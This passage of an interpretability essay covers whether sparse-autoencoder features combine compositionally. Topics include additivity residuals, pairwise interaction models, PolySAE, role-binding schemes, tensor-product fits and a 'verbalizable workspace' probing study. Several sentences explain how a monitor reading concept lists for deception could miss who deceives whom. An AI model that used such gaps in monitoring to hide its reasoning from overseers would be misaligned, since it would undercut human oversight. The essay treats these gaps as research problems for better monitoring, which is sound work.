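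A sum can fit this well because it does not have to use the effects measured when each latent is active alone. A raises the response by 1 when B is absent and by 3 when B is present, and the best fit uses the average, 2. A researcher who tested each latent alone and added the results would predict 0 for neither latent, 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for both. The mean squared error of these predictions is 1, which is 44% of the variance and four times the error of the best-fitting sum.

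The same calculation works for any number of latents. Write a = 1 if A is kept and a = −1 if it is removed, and define b in the same way for B. The four responses are then exactly

g = 1.5 + a + b + 0.5ab

Since A and B are kept or removed independently, the three varying terms are uncorrelated, and the variance is the sum of their squared coefficients, 1 + 1 + 0.25. The additive fit captures everything except the last term. With more latents, there is one such term for every group, and its coefficient is the group's interaction, averaged over all choices for the other latents, divided by 2 for each member of the group. Ma and colleagues prove the general result, which for even chances is

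SAR₁ = (1/V) Σ (I_G / 2ⁿ)²

Here V is the variance of the responses, the sum runs over all groups G of two or more latents, n is the number of latents in G, and I_G is the average interaction among them. An average effect of 2 from a single latent adds 1 to the variance, while an interaction of 2 between two latents adds only 0.25. The residual can therefore be small even when interactions are large, as in the example. Averaging can also hide an interaction between two latents. If the interaction is 2 when a third latent is present and −2 when that latent is absent, it averages to zero and appears only in the term for all three.

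Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 for each prompt, fitted the additive model to 256 of them and measured its errors on the other 128. *PolySHAP* also fits polynomials to results from random subsets, to divide credit for a model's output among its inputs.

### Eighteen settings and a rotation

The main experiments cover three models (Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) and six behaviours, including name copying, subject-verb agreement, fact recall and number comparison. In these 18 settings, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so the best sums explained roughly 92% to 98% of the variance. Residuals were higher for fact recall than for name copying or agreement in all three models.

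Small residuals might be due more to the later layers than to the latents. If those layers respond almost linearly to changes of this size, any way of dividing up the activation will look additive. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that span the same space and have the same total. For three contributions x, y and z, one such set is (−x + 2y + 2z)/3, (2x − y + 2z)/3 and (2x + 2y − z)/3, which add up to x + y + z. They then kept and removed these mixtures in the same way as the latents.

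The latents had the lower median residual in all 18 settings, though some of the differences were tiny.

| Setting | Latents | Rotated mixtures | Prompts on which latents did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject-verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama, number comparison | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Gemma, indirect object | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, number comparison | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

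This is good evidence that the SAE's directions suit the network's later computation better than arbitrary directions in the same space. But random mixtures are a weak baseline. Keeping only the first mixture above leaves x at a strength of −1/3, while real latents never have negative strengths. The network may respond less regularly to such activations just because they are unusual. Comparing an SAE's latents with compounds of the same latents would avoid this problem, and would also help test whether the SAE has found the right units.

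The residual depends heavily on the layer. For factual recall in Mistral, it fell from 0.27 at layer 8 to 0.06 at layer 24, and it fell between the earliest and latest layers in eight of nine comparisons. The rotated mixtures showed the same trend, so part of the drop occurs because fewer layers remain to create interactions. Halving the amount removed also lowered the residual in eight of nine settings. Residuals are therefore comparable only when the layer, the size of the change and the number of latents are the same.

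Across six SAEs for one layer of Gemma 3 1B, a higher residual was associated with more mistakes in predicting whether a subset of features would raise or lower the response. Reconstruction error was almost unrelated to these mistakes, so it did not reliably indicate additivity.

### Training a dictionary for fewer interactions

If the amount of interaction depends on the directions, researchers can try to learn directions that interact less. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) does this for crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but use one set of latents to rebuild the activations of several layers. The neurons that follow add up contributions from many latents before applying a nonlinear function. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the latent that contributed most to a neuron supplied on average 30% of the total absolute contribution from all latents.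 A training penalty on the other contributions raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. With one setting of the penalty, keeping only the largest contribution to each middle-layer neuron retained 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

This measure tracks how many latents share a neuron, but latents can share a neuron without interacting. If two latents contribute 3 and 2 to a neuron with a ReLU and no offset, the neuron gives 5, so the effects add exactly. With an offset of −4, the neuron gives 0 for either latent alone and 1 for both. The measure is the same in both cases because it comes from an upper bound on the error. Still, latents have less opportunity to interact in neurons with one dominant input, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports similar results from removing latents according to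 a more exact interaction index that takes far more compute. The interactions in a table therefore depend on the dictionary as well as the network, and anyone who finds many should check whether another dictionary has fewer.

### Adding terms for pairs

A pairwise model adds one number for each pair of latents that are kept together. Sixteen latents have 120 pairs, so the model has 137 coefficients, including the constant and the 16 single effects. Ma and colleagues found that it ranked held-out subsets more accurately in all 18 settings. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual responses, which they call rank fidelity, rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Models with 120 random triples in place of the pairs did worse in every setting, so the improvement did not come just from having more coefficients. Pairs recovered 83% of the residual for factual recall in Mistral but only 28% for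 number comparison in Gemma, so they did not always account for most of the interaction.

The gain was much larger when they combined steering directions, which are vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They took 16 published directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each acting at a different layer, and tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. They fitted the models to half the combinations and tested them on the rest.

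| Model of the combined effect | Residual | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects only | 0.642 | 0.587 |
| Single effects and pairs | 0.389 | 0.779 |

Adding single effects is thus a poor way to choose among combinations of these directions, even though it works well for removing latents at one layer. One likely reason is that a direction added at an early layer changes the activations that later directions act on. Another is that the experiment measures accuracy, which changes only when one answer overtakes another. Suppose a wrong answer leads the right one by 1.5, and each of two directions raises the right answer's score by 1. Accuracy is then 0 with neither direction, 0 with either one alone, and 1 with both. The best additive fit to these four values leaves a third of their variance unexplained, even though the effects on the score add exactly. Averaging over 1,400 questions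 smooths such jumps but may not remove them. Anyone reporting an interaction should therefore check whether it also appears in the raw scores.

The improvement also varied by subject. Rank fidelity rose from 0.317 to 0.713 in chemistry but fell in four of the 14 subjects, including law, where it dropped from 0.506 to 0.416. Perhaps it fell partly because 512 combinations are few for fitting 137 coefficients.

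### When interactions count as structure

We would expect additive effects from a bag of features, although addition also counts as a rule of combination. As with the coloured shapes, a sum cannot pick out every set of combinations, so some kinds of structure require interactions.

Interactions alone do not make a set of features compositional, because an arbitrary table could contain them too. The pairwise models are tables of this kind, since Ma and colleagues fit 120 new pair coefficients for every prompt. Their held-out subsets are new selections from the same 16 latents, so they contain no new pairs. On average, each pair had been kept together in about 64 of the 256 subsets used for fitting. The good predictions on held-out subsets show that much of a pair's effect does not depend on which other latents are present, but the models cannot predict the interaction of two latents that nobody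 has tested together.

A rule over classes of features would do that. In the following invented example, a "not" latent alone does not change how positive a review sounds.

| Latents | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "good" | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| "not", "bad" | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| "not", "cruel" | −4 | 2 | 6 |

The first two rows fit the rule that negation multiplies the effect of an evaluative word by −½. "Cruel" alone has an effect of −4, so the rule predicts +2 for "not cruel", which matches the third row. The average interaction in the first two rows is zero, so a baseline that uses this average would predict −4 for "not cruel" and get the sign wrong.

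To look for such rules in a real dictionary, we would first sort the latents into classes without using their interactions, for example by the kind of word on which they fire. We would then fit a rule on some pairs, use it to predict the interactions of other pairs, and compare its errors with those from predicting the average interaction every time and from fitting the rule to shuffled classes. If the rule does no better than it does with shuffled classes, the interactions may still be real, but we can only list them pair by pair.

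### Does PolySAE supply a rule?

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) keeps an ordinary SAE's encoder but adds interaction terms for pairs and triples of latents to the decoder's usual weighted sum. Its main example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE must either give "Starbucks" its own latent or represent it as "star" plus "coffee", which would look the same as a text that happens to mention both. PolySAE can add a further direction when the two latents fire together.

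A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, and a separate direction for each would take about 100 billion numbers in GPT-2 Small. PolySAE avoids this by giving each latent i a short vector uᵢ, typically of 64 numbers. Apart from a constant factor, the pair (i, j) adds

zᵢ zⱼ C(uᵢ ∗ uⱼ)

to the rebuilt activation, where zᵢ and zⱼ are the latents' strengths, ∗ multiplies the vectors number by number, and C is a matrix that all pairs share. The extra terms increase the size of the SAE by only about 3%.

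This has the form of a general rule, because latents with similar vectors act as a class and must interact with any given latent in similar ways. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, with (2, 0) for "coffee", (1.9, 0.1) for "tea" and (1, 3) for "star". Multiplying entry by entry with "star" gives (2, 0) for "coffee" and (1.9, 0.3) for "tea", which are still similar. The decoder also assigns a direction to every pair, including pairs that never fired together in training.

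"Starbucks" is an odd example of such a rule, because someone who understands "star" and "coffee" couldn't infer that together they name a company, and "star" with "tea" doesn't name a similar one. In this respect it resembles the idioms that Fodor and Pylyshyn treated as exceptions to compositionality. Other examples, such as "genetic" with "modification", are closer to ordinary composition.

The evidence that the pair terms capture a rule is weaker than the evidence that PolySAE learns useful latents. In 12 comparisons across four language models, the best single latent for a classification task had an F1 score about 8% higher on average with PolySAE. But PolySAE's reconstruction error was lower in only three of the 12, equal in two and higher in seven. The ordinary decoder is a special case of PolySAE's, so we would expect the error to fall if multiplication described a large part of the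 activations that addition misses.

Koromilas and colleagues also show that the strength of a pair's interaction is almost unrelated to how often its latents fire together (correlation 0.06), whereas the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents correlates strongly with joint firing (0.82). The pair terms therefore don't merely record frequency, but random numbers would also be unrelated to it. A language model rated 70,000 interacting pairs by how well each matched the concept its two latents imply, and 12% scored above 0.9. That result is more impressive if randomly matched pairs that share the same contexts score much lower.

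PolySAE's steering experiment does not test the pair terms, because it adds only a plain sum of two latents' ordinary directions to GPT-2's activations. The experiment covered 27 concepts. Adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil", for example, led the model to name the Keystone XL pipeline. For 21 of the concepts, PolySAE's directions raised the target word's rank more than an ordinary SAE's did, which is evidence for the quality of its latents. A test of whether the pair term matters would compare the effects of each direction alone, the two together, and the two together with the pair's own direction.

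Even an accurate pair term would describe only how to reconstruct one layer's activations, not how later layers use them. A direct test of the rule would be to train PolySAE without any text in which certain pairs fire together, then use the learned vectors to predict the activations on those texts. If PolySAE has learned how classes of features combine, its predictions should be closer to the actual activations than those of the same decoder without its pair terms, and closer than its own predictions after the vectors are shuffled among latents.

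## Testing whether roles are represented

A rule for "not" helps only if the network tracks which word "not" applies to. "Good but not cheap" and "cheap but not good" involve the same features but describe different restaurants. The fourth of the six conditions, roles, requires the network to represent such pairings and to reuse the same fillers and roles in different pairings.

Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If the duck's vector is (2, 1) and the capybara's is (1, 3), their sum is (3, 4) whichever animal is on top. Adding role vectors, such as (5, 0) for "top" and (0, 5) for "bottom", doesn't help, because both scenes then contain the same four vectors and sum to (8, 9). If a network stores the whole scene in one vector, the role has to change the filler's vector in some way. If it spreads the scene over several tokens, it has to mark which tokens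 belong together.

### Ways to mark who is on top

One remedy is to give each role its own matrix. If x is on top of y, the network stores

r = Ax + By

Suppose a duck is (2, 1), a capybara is (1, 3), A leaves a vector unchanged, and B swaps its two coordinates. A duck on a capybara is (2, 1) + (3, 1) = (5, 2), and a capybara on a duck is (1, 3) + (1, 2) = (2, 5). In a space with many dimensions, random matrices A and B send each feature v to nearly perpendicular directions, Av and Bv, so the inner product of r with Bv measures how strongly the feature is present in the bottom animal. Each extra role adds another set of directions, which increases interference.

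The scheme also works for nested structures. If M₁ and M₂ mark the first and second branches of a tree, the second branch of the first branch gets M₁M₂ and the first branch of the second gets M₂M₁. These matrices are usually different. A network could use the scheme to distinguish the two clauses of Fodor and Pylyshyn's "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally".

Wattenberg and Viégas call the separate copies of a feature that an SAE would probably learn for each role "echo features", and they show how these could mislead someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. In their hypothetical example, a layer adds information about the previous token to each token, so toxic content has one direction, v, for the current word and another, Av, for the previous word. A probe trained on the last token of each prompt, which may be a harmless function word, could predict toxicity well but find only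 Av. Subtracting Av from every token would then remove the record of the previous word's toxicity but leave v, which may matter more for predicting the next word.

To show that latents are echoes, researchers would need to find one matrix that turns each latent for the top role into its partner for the bottom role. The matrix would also have to predict partners that the researchers left out of the fit, because in n dimensions some matrix perfectly fits any n or fewer pairs whose top-role latents are linearly independent.

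Tensor products, Smolensky's proposal, give each role a vector too. Binding multiplies every coordinate of the filler by every coordinate of the role. If "top" is (1, 0) and "bottom" is (1, 1), the duck on the capybara looks like this:

| | Duck on top | Capybara at the bottom | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate of the filler | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Second coordinate of the filler | 1, 0 | 3, 3 | 4, 3 |

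To find the animal on top, we use the vector (1, −1), whose inner product is 1 with "top" and 0 with "bottom". Applying it to the two rows of the sum gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, so the top animal is (2, 1), the duck. The vector (0, 1) does the same for the bottom role and returns (1, 3), the capybara. This operation, called unbinding, is exact if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Exact unbinding of six roles therefore needs at least six dimensions, though unbinding can work approximately with fewer.

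Researchers don't expect to find such a grid in a network's activations, so they assume that a further matrix W turns it into an ordinary vector. For any single role, binding followed by W is the same as multiplying the filler by a matrix, as in Ax + By. The two schemes differ only if the role vectors have fewer dimensions than there are roles, because the roles must then share a few underlying matrices. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major schemes for storing symbolic structures in vectors are special cases of tensor products followed by W, so a good fit does not show which of them a network uses.

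An SAE would again tend to learn one latent for each pair of filler and role. McCoy and colleagues used 1,130 roles to describe the sentences in a single task. With a hundred words as fillers, the SAE could learn up to 113,000 latents.

Transformers have other options because they keep a separate vector for each token. In "the duck is above and the capybara is below", the network could add one identifier, say (10, 0), to the vectors for "duck" and "above", and another, (0, 10), to those for "capybara" and "below". The vector for "duck" becomes (12, 1) and the one for "capybara" becomes (1, 13). Addition is enough here because the two animals never share a vector. A later layer can find the animal that is above by matching its identifier to that of "above", and swapping the animals' identifiers would swap their represented positions. An SAE might learn a latent for the identifier (10, 0),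 but it would fire on a duck in one text and a lawyer in the next, with no identifiable property common to the texts. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that such a "feature" may have no interpretation in terms of the network's inputs, processing or outputs.

A pointer is similar, but the mark has a meaning of its own. The token "above" could store its subject's position, the second token, and an attention layer could then retrieve the information stored there. A latent for the pointer would have a readable label, "second token", but that label wouldn't include the duck.

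| Mechanism | What the network stores | What an SAE would probably list |
|---|---|---|
| A matrix for each role | Ax + By in one vector | "Echo" latents, with one copy of each feature per role |
| Tensor product | A sum of filler-role grids in one vector | One latent for each filler-role pair |
| Shared identifier | The same mark on tokens that belong together | Latents that nobody can label |
| Pointer | The position of the filler's token | Latents for positions, without the filler |

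Some relations may exist only between tokens. Researchers could use the relative positions of two words' vectors in a middle layer of BERT, an early transformer, to recover how far apart the words are in the sentence's parse tree. A list of features for each token would omit this distance.

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that language models bind entities using identifiers, and later researchers have looked for other mechanisms as well. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, *Mixing Mechanisms*, about how models retrieve bound entities. Researchers can distinguish mechanisms that normally give the same answer by testing a case where their answers would differ. For example, a researcher could give a model a text in which the duck comes first and is above, ask which animal is above, and replace the activation at the last token of the question with one from a text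 in which the capybara comes first and is above. If the new activation contains a pointer to the first animal, the model should answer "duck", but if it contains the animal itself, the model should answer "capybara". The result may depend on the layer, since a model that follows a pointer eventually retrieves the animal itself.

### Fitting roles and fillers to a network

The tensor product account predicts a network's activations from a description of the input, so researchers can test it directly. McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. For a network that encodes its input in one vector, it works as follows:

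1. Choose the fillers and roles, such as letters and their positions in a sequence.
2. Learn a vector for each filler and each role, together with the matrix W and a constant offset, so that the resulting vectors come as close as possible to the network's own.
3. Put the fitted vector in place of the network's vector and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right output.

Zhang Enyan and Thomas McCoy used this method in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six items from a vocabulary of twenty. On average, the fitted vectors explained 94% of the variance in the activations, and the networks gave the right output for 99.97% of items when they used the fitted vectors. For one type of network that reversed sequences, the fitted vectors explained only 83% of the variance but caused no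 errors, so the unexplained part did not matter for the output.

They also fitted sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The fillers were the words, and the roles were subject, verb and object. For language models, they used the last layer's activation at the full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. The R² was 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B, 0.71 for Qwen3-8B and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B. For three embedding models, R² was at least 0.90.

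Zhang and McCoy then built other interpretability tools from the fitted vectors without training them separately:

- Probes. Unbinding a role and comparing the result with each filler's vector gives a linear probe. For Qwen3-8B, this probe identified the subject of 99.7% of sentences, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary trained probe.
- Analogies. The vector for ⟨2 1 7⟩ minus that for ⟨3 1 0⟩ plus that for ⟨3 5 0⟩ should be close to the vector for ⟨2 5 7⟩. For the six-item sequences, the nearest vector was the right one 99.2% of the time with the networks' own activations, and differences taken from the fit did at least as well.
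- SAEs. A dictionary with one latent for each of the 159 pairs of word and role explained 96% of the variance on average.

Linear probes could not always read the networks' codes accurately. In the gated recurrent network that reversed sequences, a trained linear probe identified the first item only 59% of the time, although the network made no mistakes on its own and almost none with the fitted vectors. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network does not represent a role.

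Zhang and McCoy also trained ordinary SAEs with a fixed number of active latents and tested how well the latents matched pairs such as "actor as subject". They matched each latent to the pair it tracked best, then measured how often it fired more strongly on a sentence with the pair than on one without it. Average scores for the three language models ranged from 94% to 98%. But this measure hardly penalises latents that ignore role. A latent that fires equally for "actor" as subject and as object would score about 99.4% for "actor as subject", because only one in 77 of the other sentences has "actor" as its object, and a tie counts as half. Latents that track words and ignore their roles could therefore produce the reported scores. A better test would compare how strongly the latent fires across sentences that all contain "actor", half of them with it as the subject.

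### Why a good fit can still be a list

Twenty items in six positions make 120 pairs. Suppose a network had an unrelated vector for each pair and represented a sequence by adding six of them. The analogies would hold exactly, because going from ⟨2 1 7⟩ to ⟨2 5 7⟩ and going from ⟨3 1 0⟩ to ⟨3 5 0⟩ would both replace the vector for "1 in second place" with the vector for "5 in second place". Probes and SAEs could also succeed if the 120 vectors were different enough to tell apart. The results so far are good evidence that the contributions of different positions are added together, but they do not show that the vectors for "5 in second place" and "5 in third place" have anything in common.

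Tensor products become a stronger claim when their vectors have few dimensions. In an activation space of 256 dimensions, a list of 120 unrelated vectors takes 120 × 256 = 30,720 numbers. Fillers with 8 dimensions and roles with 4 take far fewer:

- Twenty fillers take 20 × 8 = 160 numbers.
- Six roles take 6 × 4 = 24.
- The matrix W, which turns a grid of 32 numbers into 256, takes 8,192.

The total is 8,376 parameters, excluding the constant offset. All 120 pair vectors would then have to lie in a 32-dimensional space, whereas unrelated vectors would not. Role vectors need more than four dimensions to unbind six roles exactly, but giving them six raises the total to only 12,484.

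Zhang and McCoy's main fits were much larger. For the sequences, they used 64 dimensions each for fillers and roles, so W alone had over a million numbers for the 256-dimensional networks. For sentences in language models, they used 256 dimensions for 82 words and 4 dimensions for three roles. McCoy and colleagues explain that such sizes are a problem because, with at least as many filler dimensions as fillers and as many role dimensions as roles, each pair can have its own cell in the grid. W can then assign an arbitrary vector to each cell, and such a fit is just a list of vectors.

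McCoy and colleagues confirmed this with two networks whose codes they knew. One used tensor products, and the other used an unrelated random vector for each pair. DISCOVER fitted both well, and only a test on pairs left out of the fit distinguished them. The test succeeded for the tensor products and failed completely for the list of random vectors.

### Leaving pairs out

To run this test on a trained network, researchers fit the vectors to inputs that never contain certain pairs, such as C in third place, and then predict the activations for inputs that do. The network's own training data can include every pair. This tests whether the network's vector for "C in third place" can be predicted from its activations for C in other places and for other letters in third place.

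Zhang and McCoy report a small version of this test in an appendix. They left out one item in each of the six positions, then tested the fit on sequences that contained at least one of the left-out item-position pairs. The average R² fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. If the pairs had unrelated vectors of similar size, and the fit used the position's average vector in place of each missing one, we would expect a drop of about 0.2. The much smaller drop is good evidence that the networks reuse fillers and roles.

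The accuracy of the outputs, which averaged 94%, is harder to interpret. The network may get a missing pair right by elimination, because five letters in familiar positions leave only one position for the sixth. McCoy and colleagues therefore use a demanding baseline, which assumes that the fit captures which letters are present but not where n of them belong. The chance of guessing their order correctly is then 1/n!, which is 100% for one missing pair, 50% for two and 4% for four. If Zhang and McCoy sampled their sequences evenly, about 88% contained only one missing pair, and the baseline for the whole set would also be about 94%.

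For sentences, they left out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. The average R² was 0.95, compared with 0.97 on sentences without those noun-role pairs. They ran this test only on the three embedding models.

McCoy and colleagues tested seven language models on lists of five nouns and sentences with two clauses. A language model doesn't normally reconstruct the preceding text from the vector at a full stop, so they trained a separate decoder to do this, then gave it the fitted vectors. With up to five missing pairs, accuracy was well above the baseline in all seven models, except in the first layer of some.

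These tests needed a penalty that removes unused dimensions. For each dimension, the penalty adds the length of the vector of filler values and the length of the vector of role values, so a dimension adds nothing to the penalty only if all its values are zero. When McCoy and colleagues tuned the penalty on inputs with five missing pairs, accuracy for Gemma, Llama and OLMo was zero without it and between 86% and 90% with it. The networks were the same in both cases, so the unpenalised fits must have missed a shared structure. Researchers therefore can't conclude from a failure on missing pairs that a network uses a list, unless they have also tried smaller or penalised fits.

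They also fitted GPT-OSS on six tasks, including arithmetic, logic and rewriting sentences. The fits replaced the vectors for all variable input tokens in every layer, and the model had to answer using these replacements. With pairs missing, accuracy was well above the baseline for every task except arithmetic. In the runs used for tuning, with two missing pairs, accuracy was 43% for arithmetic, below the baseline of 50%, and at least 94% for the other five tasks. However, GPT-OSS has a separate vector for each token, so a word's identity can be stored at its own token while the token's place in the sequence supplies the role. Some of this success may therefore not require binding within a vector. The results for full stops are better evidence of such binding, because one vector has to hold the whole sentence.

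### Which roles, and whether the network uses them

A fit only tests the roles that researchers propose. McCoy and colleagues compared several sets of roles for networks that manipulated letters. Roles based on a letter's position counted from both ends fitted best, with an average accuracy of at least 97% for each type of network and task. Giving every letter the same role fitted poorly, except in networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. Defining each letter's role by its two neighbours gave 729 roles instead of 21 but fitted worse, so the number of roles does not explain why counting from both ends worked best.

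A richer set of roles can fit anything a simpler set fits, so the best fit may include distinctions that the network does not make. If a network encodes only each item's position from the left, roles that specify positions from both ends will fit it just as well. To find which distinctions are necessary, researchers would have to remove distinctions until the fit gets worse.

For complex sentences, word positions counted from both ends of the sentence fitted the vectors at full stops much better than grammatical roles did. Those vectors seem to record mainly word order. A monitor looking for deception would need more than word order, because "the user deceived the model" and "the user was deceived by the model" both start with "the user", but the user is the deceiver only in the first. In the GPT-OSS tasks, roles designed for each task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second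 letter of the list named x", fitted best.

To test whether GPT-OSS uses these roles, McCoy and colleagues made edits like the one that moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer. Each edit subtracts the fitted vector for one pair and adds the vector for another. Across 31 types of edit, the model's output matched the edited input an average of 90% of the time. In two of the language tasks, edits based on the sentence's structure worked much better than edits based only on word order.

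These edits show that the model uses the fitted vectors, which a probe cannot show, but they would also work if the model had only a list of pairs. If "clever" has one vector for describing the subject and an unrelated one for describing the object, subtracting one and adding the other will still work. The evidence for shared roles comes from the missing pairs. It would be more convincing to combine the two tests by predicting the vector for a missing pair, adding it to a real activation, and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

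The edits also suggest looking for roles beyond a word's own token. When McCoy and colleagues changed a filler, editing only that word's token usually worked almost as well as editing the other tokens too. When they changed a role, accuracy dropped substantially unless they also edited the other tokens. Someone who inspects only the latents on the word "clever" might therefore find its meaning but miss much of the information about what it describes.

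### A readable list of concepts that leaves out roles

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested for roles in a different kind of feature list. Gurnee and colleagues had proposed that a small part of the residual stream, the "verbalizable workspace", contains concepts that a model could put into words. Their tool, the J-lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token. The workspace component of an activation is its best approximation by a sum of a few of these directions with nonnegative strengths, so it resembles an SAE's code with words as labels. Researchers have suggested using it to monitor a model's thinking before the model writes anything. Dawlah and colleagues start from the example of the two deception sentences, which such a monitor would need to distinguish.

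The test used three models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, and 2,400 sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. The sentences came in families of four that varied who acted on whom independently of who was mentioned first. In one example, the question "Who treated someone?" followed the sentence, and the score was the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "doctor" to the probability of "lawyer".

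| Sentence | Doctor's role | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | −2.38 |

The model gets all four right. No weighted sum of "doctor comes first" and "the sentence is passive" could do this, because the role depends on the combination of the two. For the same reason, no weighted sum of colours and shapes could pick out black circles and white triangles.

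Dawlah and colleagues trained linear probes to read the role from four sources: the full residual stream, its workspace component of up to 16 directions, the remainder after subtracting that component, and a random 16-dimensional subspace. The random subspace controls for the workspace's small size. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the three models. Chance accuracy is 0.50.

| Source | Last token, familiar word pairs | Token of the person, new word pairs |
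|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 0.98–0.99 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Remainder | 0.95–0.98 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Random subspace | 0.59–0.64 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Workspace | 0.57–0.59 | 0.51–0.52 |

At the end of the sentence, the remainder contained almost everything the probe needed, and the workspace contained less of it than a random subspace of the same size. The workspace still did poorly with probes that could multiply coordinates, with other probe settings, and at other layers. The control is imperfect because the random subspace was the same for every sentence, while the J-lens chose new directions for each one. This difference may make the workspace harder to read with a single probe.

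The near-perfect accuracy for the full stream does not show that the models have general roles, because those probes had seen the same pairs of people in training and could have learned "doctor as agent" and "teacher as agent" as separate items. When Dawlah and colleagues tested probes at the last token on a new pair, accuracy fell to 0.28 for the full stream, far below chance, and to 0.32 for the workspace. They attribute this to the probing set-up, since every source had the same problem.

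Probes at the person's own token transferred to new pairs, but only weakly. Part of the reason may be that these models process text from left to right. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "the doctor was treated by the lawyer" both begin with "the doctor", so the activation at "doctor" must be the same in both. In families like this one, no probe at the person's own token could exceed 75% accuracy.

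#### Steering and removing the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles. For each person, they looked for a direction that raised the model's preference for naming that person as the agent, then added or subtracted it. In Gemma-3-12B, this moved the score as intended by about 0.9 to 1.0, while a random direction had almost no effect.

But a push toward "doctor" might only make the model more willing to answer "doctor". In the example above, the average score is 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. A general preference for "doctor" would raise both averages and leave the gap unchanged. If the push changed whom the model represents as the agent, it should mainly raise the average for sentences in which the doctor is the patient, so the gap would shrink. The push changed the gap no more than a push toward a person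 not in the sentence, such as a chef.

This negative result is hard to interpret because a check on the editing method failed. Dawlah and colleagues swapped the workspace components of two words, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should have made the model more likely to name the other person. In all three models, that probability rose by less than 0.005, well below the 0.05 they had required. The role edits may have been too weak to affect binding or may have targeted the wrong directions.

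In the last experiment, Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active workspace directions at one layer. They compared how much this lowered scores on questions about roles and on questions about which person matched a professional description. The results below are at the person's token. The extra loss is the share of the score lost on role questions minus the share lost on the other questions.

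| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Extra loss | Extra loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

They count this as damage to binding in one of the three models, Gemma-3-27B-IT, where two other versions of the lens gave similar results. Gemma-3-12B had almost the same extra loss, but it failed a check that the two kinds of question were equally hard, so its result is unclear rather than negative. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence had almost no effect in any model.

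Removing the workspace can damage binding even if nobody can read roles from it. One possibility is that the workspace contains information the model uses to work out the role. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the most active words included "Passive" and "noun", and a model that loses the information that a sentence is passive will confuse agents with patients. Another possibility is that the removal makes it harder for later tokens to look up the person, such as the doctor in "the doctor was treated". The removal cannot always be deleting the role itself, because when the person comes first, as in that sentence, the model has not yet read the verb.

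The study covers English sentences about a few pairs of people, and most of its tests used a single layer. It does not cover SAEs. The remainder contained nearly all of the role information at the end of the sentence, and an SAE trained on the full residual stream could have latents for that information.

### Checking a dictionary for roles

Anyone with an SAE can start with the same kind of sentence family, varying the role separately from word order and voice, but with many more fillers. They should record the latents at every token, including the full stop, because the role may not be available at the filler's own token. If the same latents fire at the same strengths regardless of role, they should train a probe to detect the role from the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the probe succeeds, the dictionary has missed something the network represents.

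If some latents respond to roles, the next step is to test whether each one tracks a role regardless of its filler, a filler in one particular role, or an identifier. Identifiers are the easiest to overlook because their top examples look random. One sign of an identifier would be a latent that fires on both "duck" and "above" in one text, and on both "capybara" and "above" in another text where the capybara is on top.

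When each latent stands for a filler-role pair, researchers can fit low-dimensional filler and role vectors whose tensor products approximate the latents' directions, then use them to predict the directions of pairs left out of the fit. A useful baseline predicts each missing direction by adding the filler's average vector to the role's average vector. This baseline may predict individual directions quite well, but when several pairs are combined in one vector, it doesn't preserve which filler had which role, as the duck and the capybara showed. So if the tensor product predicts no better than addition, the latents may have familiar labels and related directions without a shared way of marking roles.

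If the prediction succeeds, the last step is to replace one pair's direction with the predicted direction for a missing pair and ask the model who did what. The answer should change only when the roles change. If the model names the new filler more often regardless of the question, the edit has made that word more likely without changing how the model assigns roles.

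## Tracing how features drive, block and select one another across layers

A latent for "the model as deceiver" affects a network's output only through what later layers do with it. Those layers might use it to continue a thriller or to refuse a request, and a second latent might block either use. The fifth of the six conditions, selection across layers, requires such effects to follow rules that hold for whole classes of features. To look for these rules, researchers first need to measure how one latent affects another in a later layer.

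### The weight between two latents

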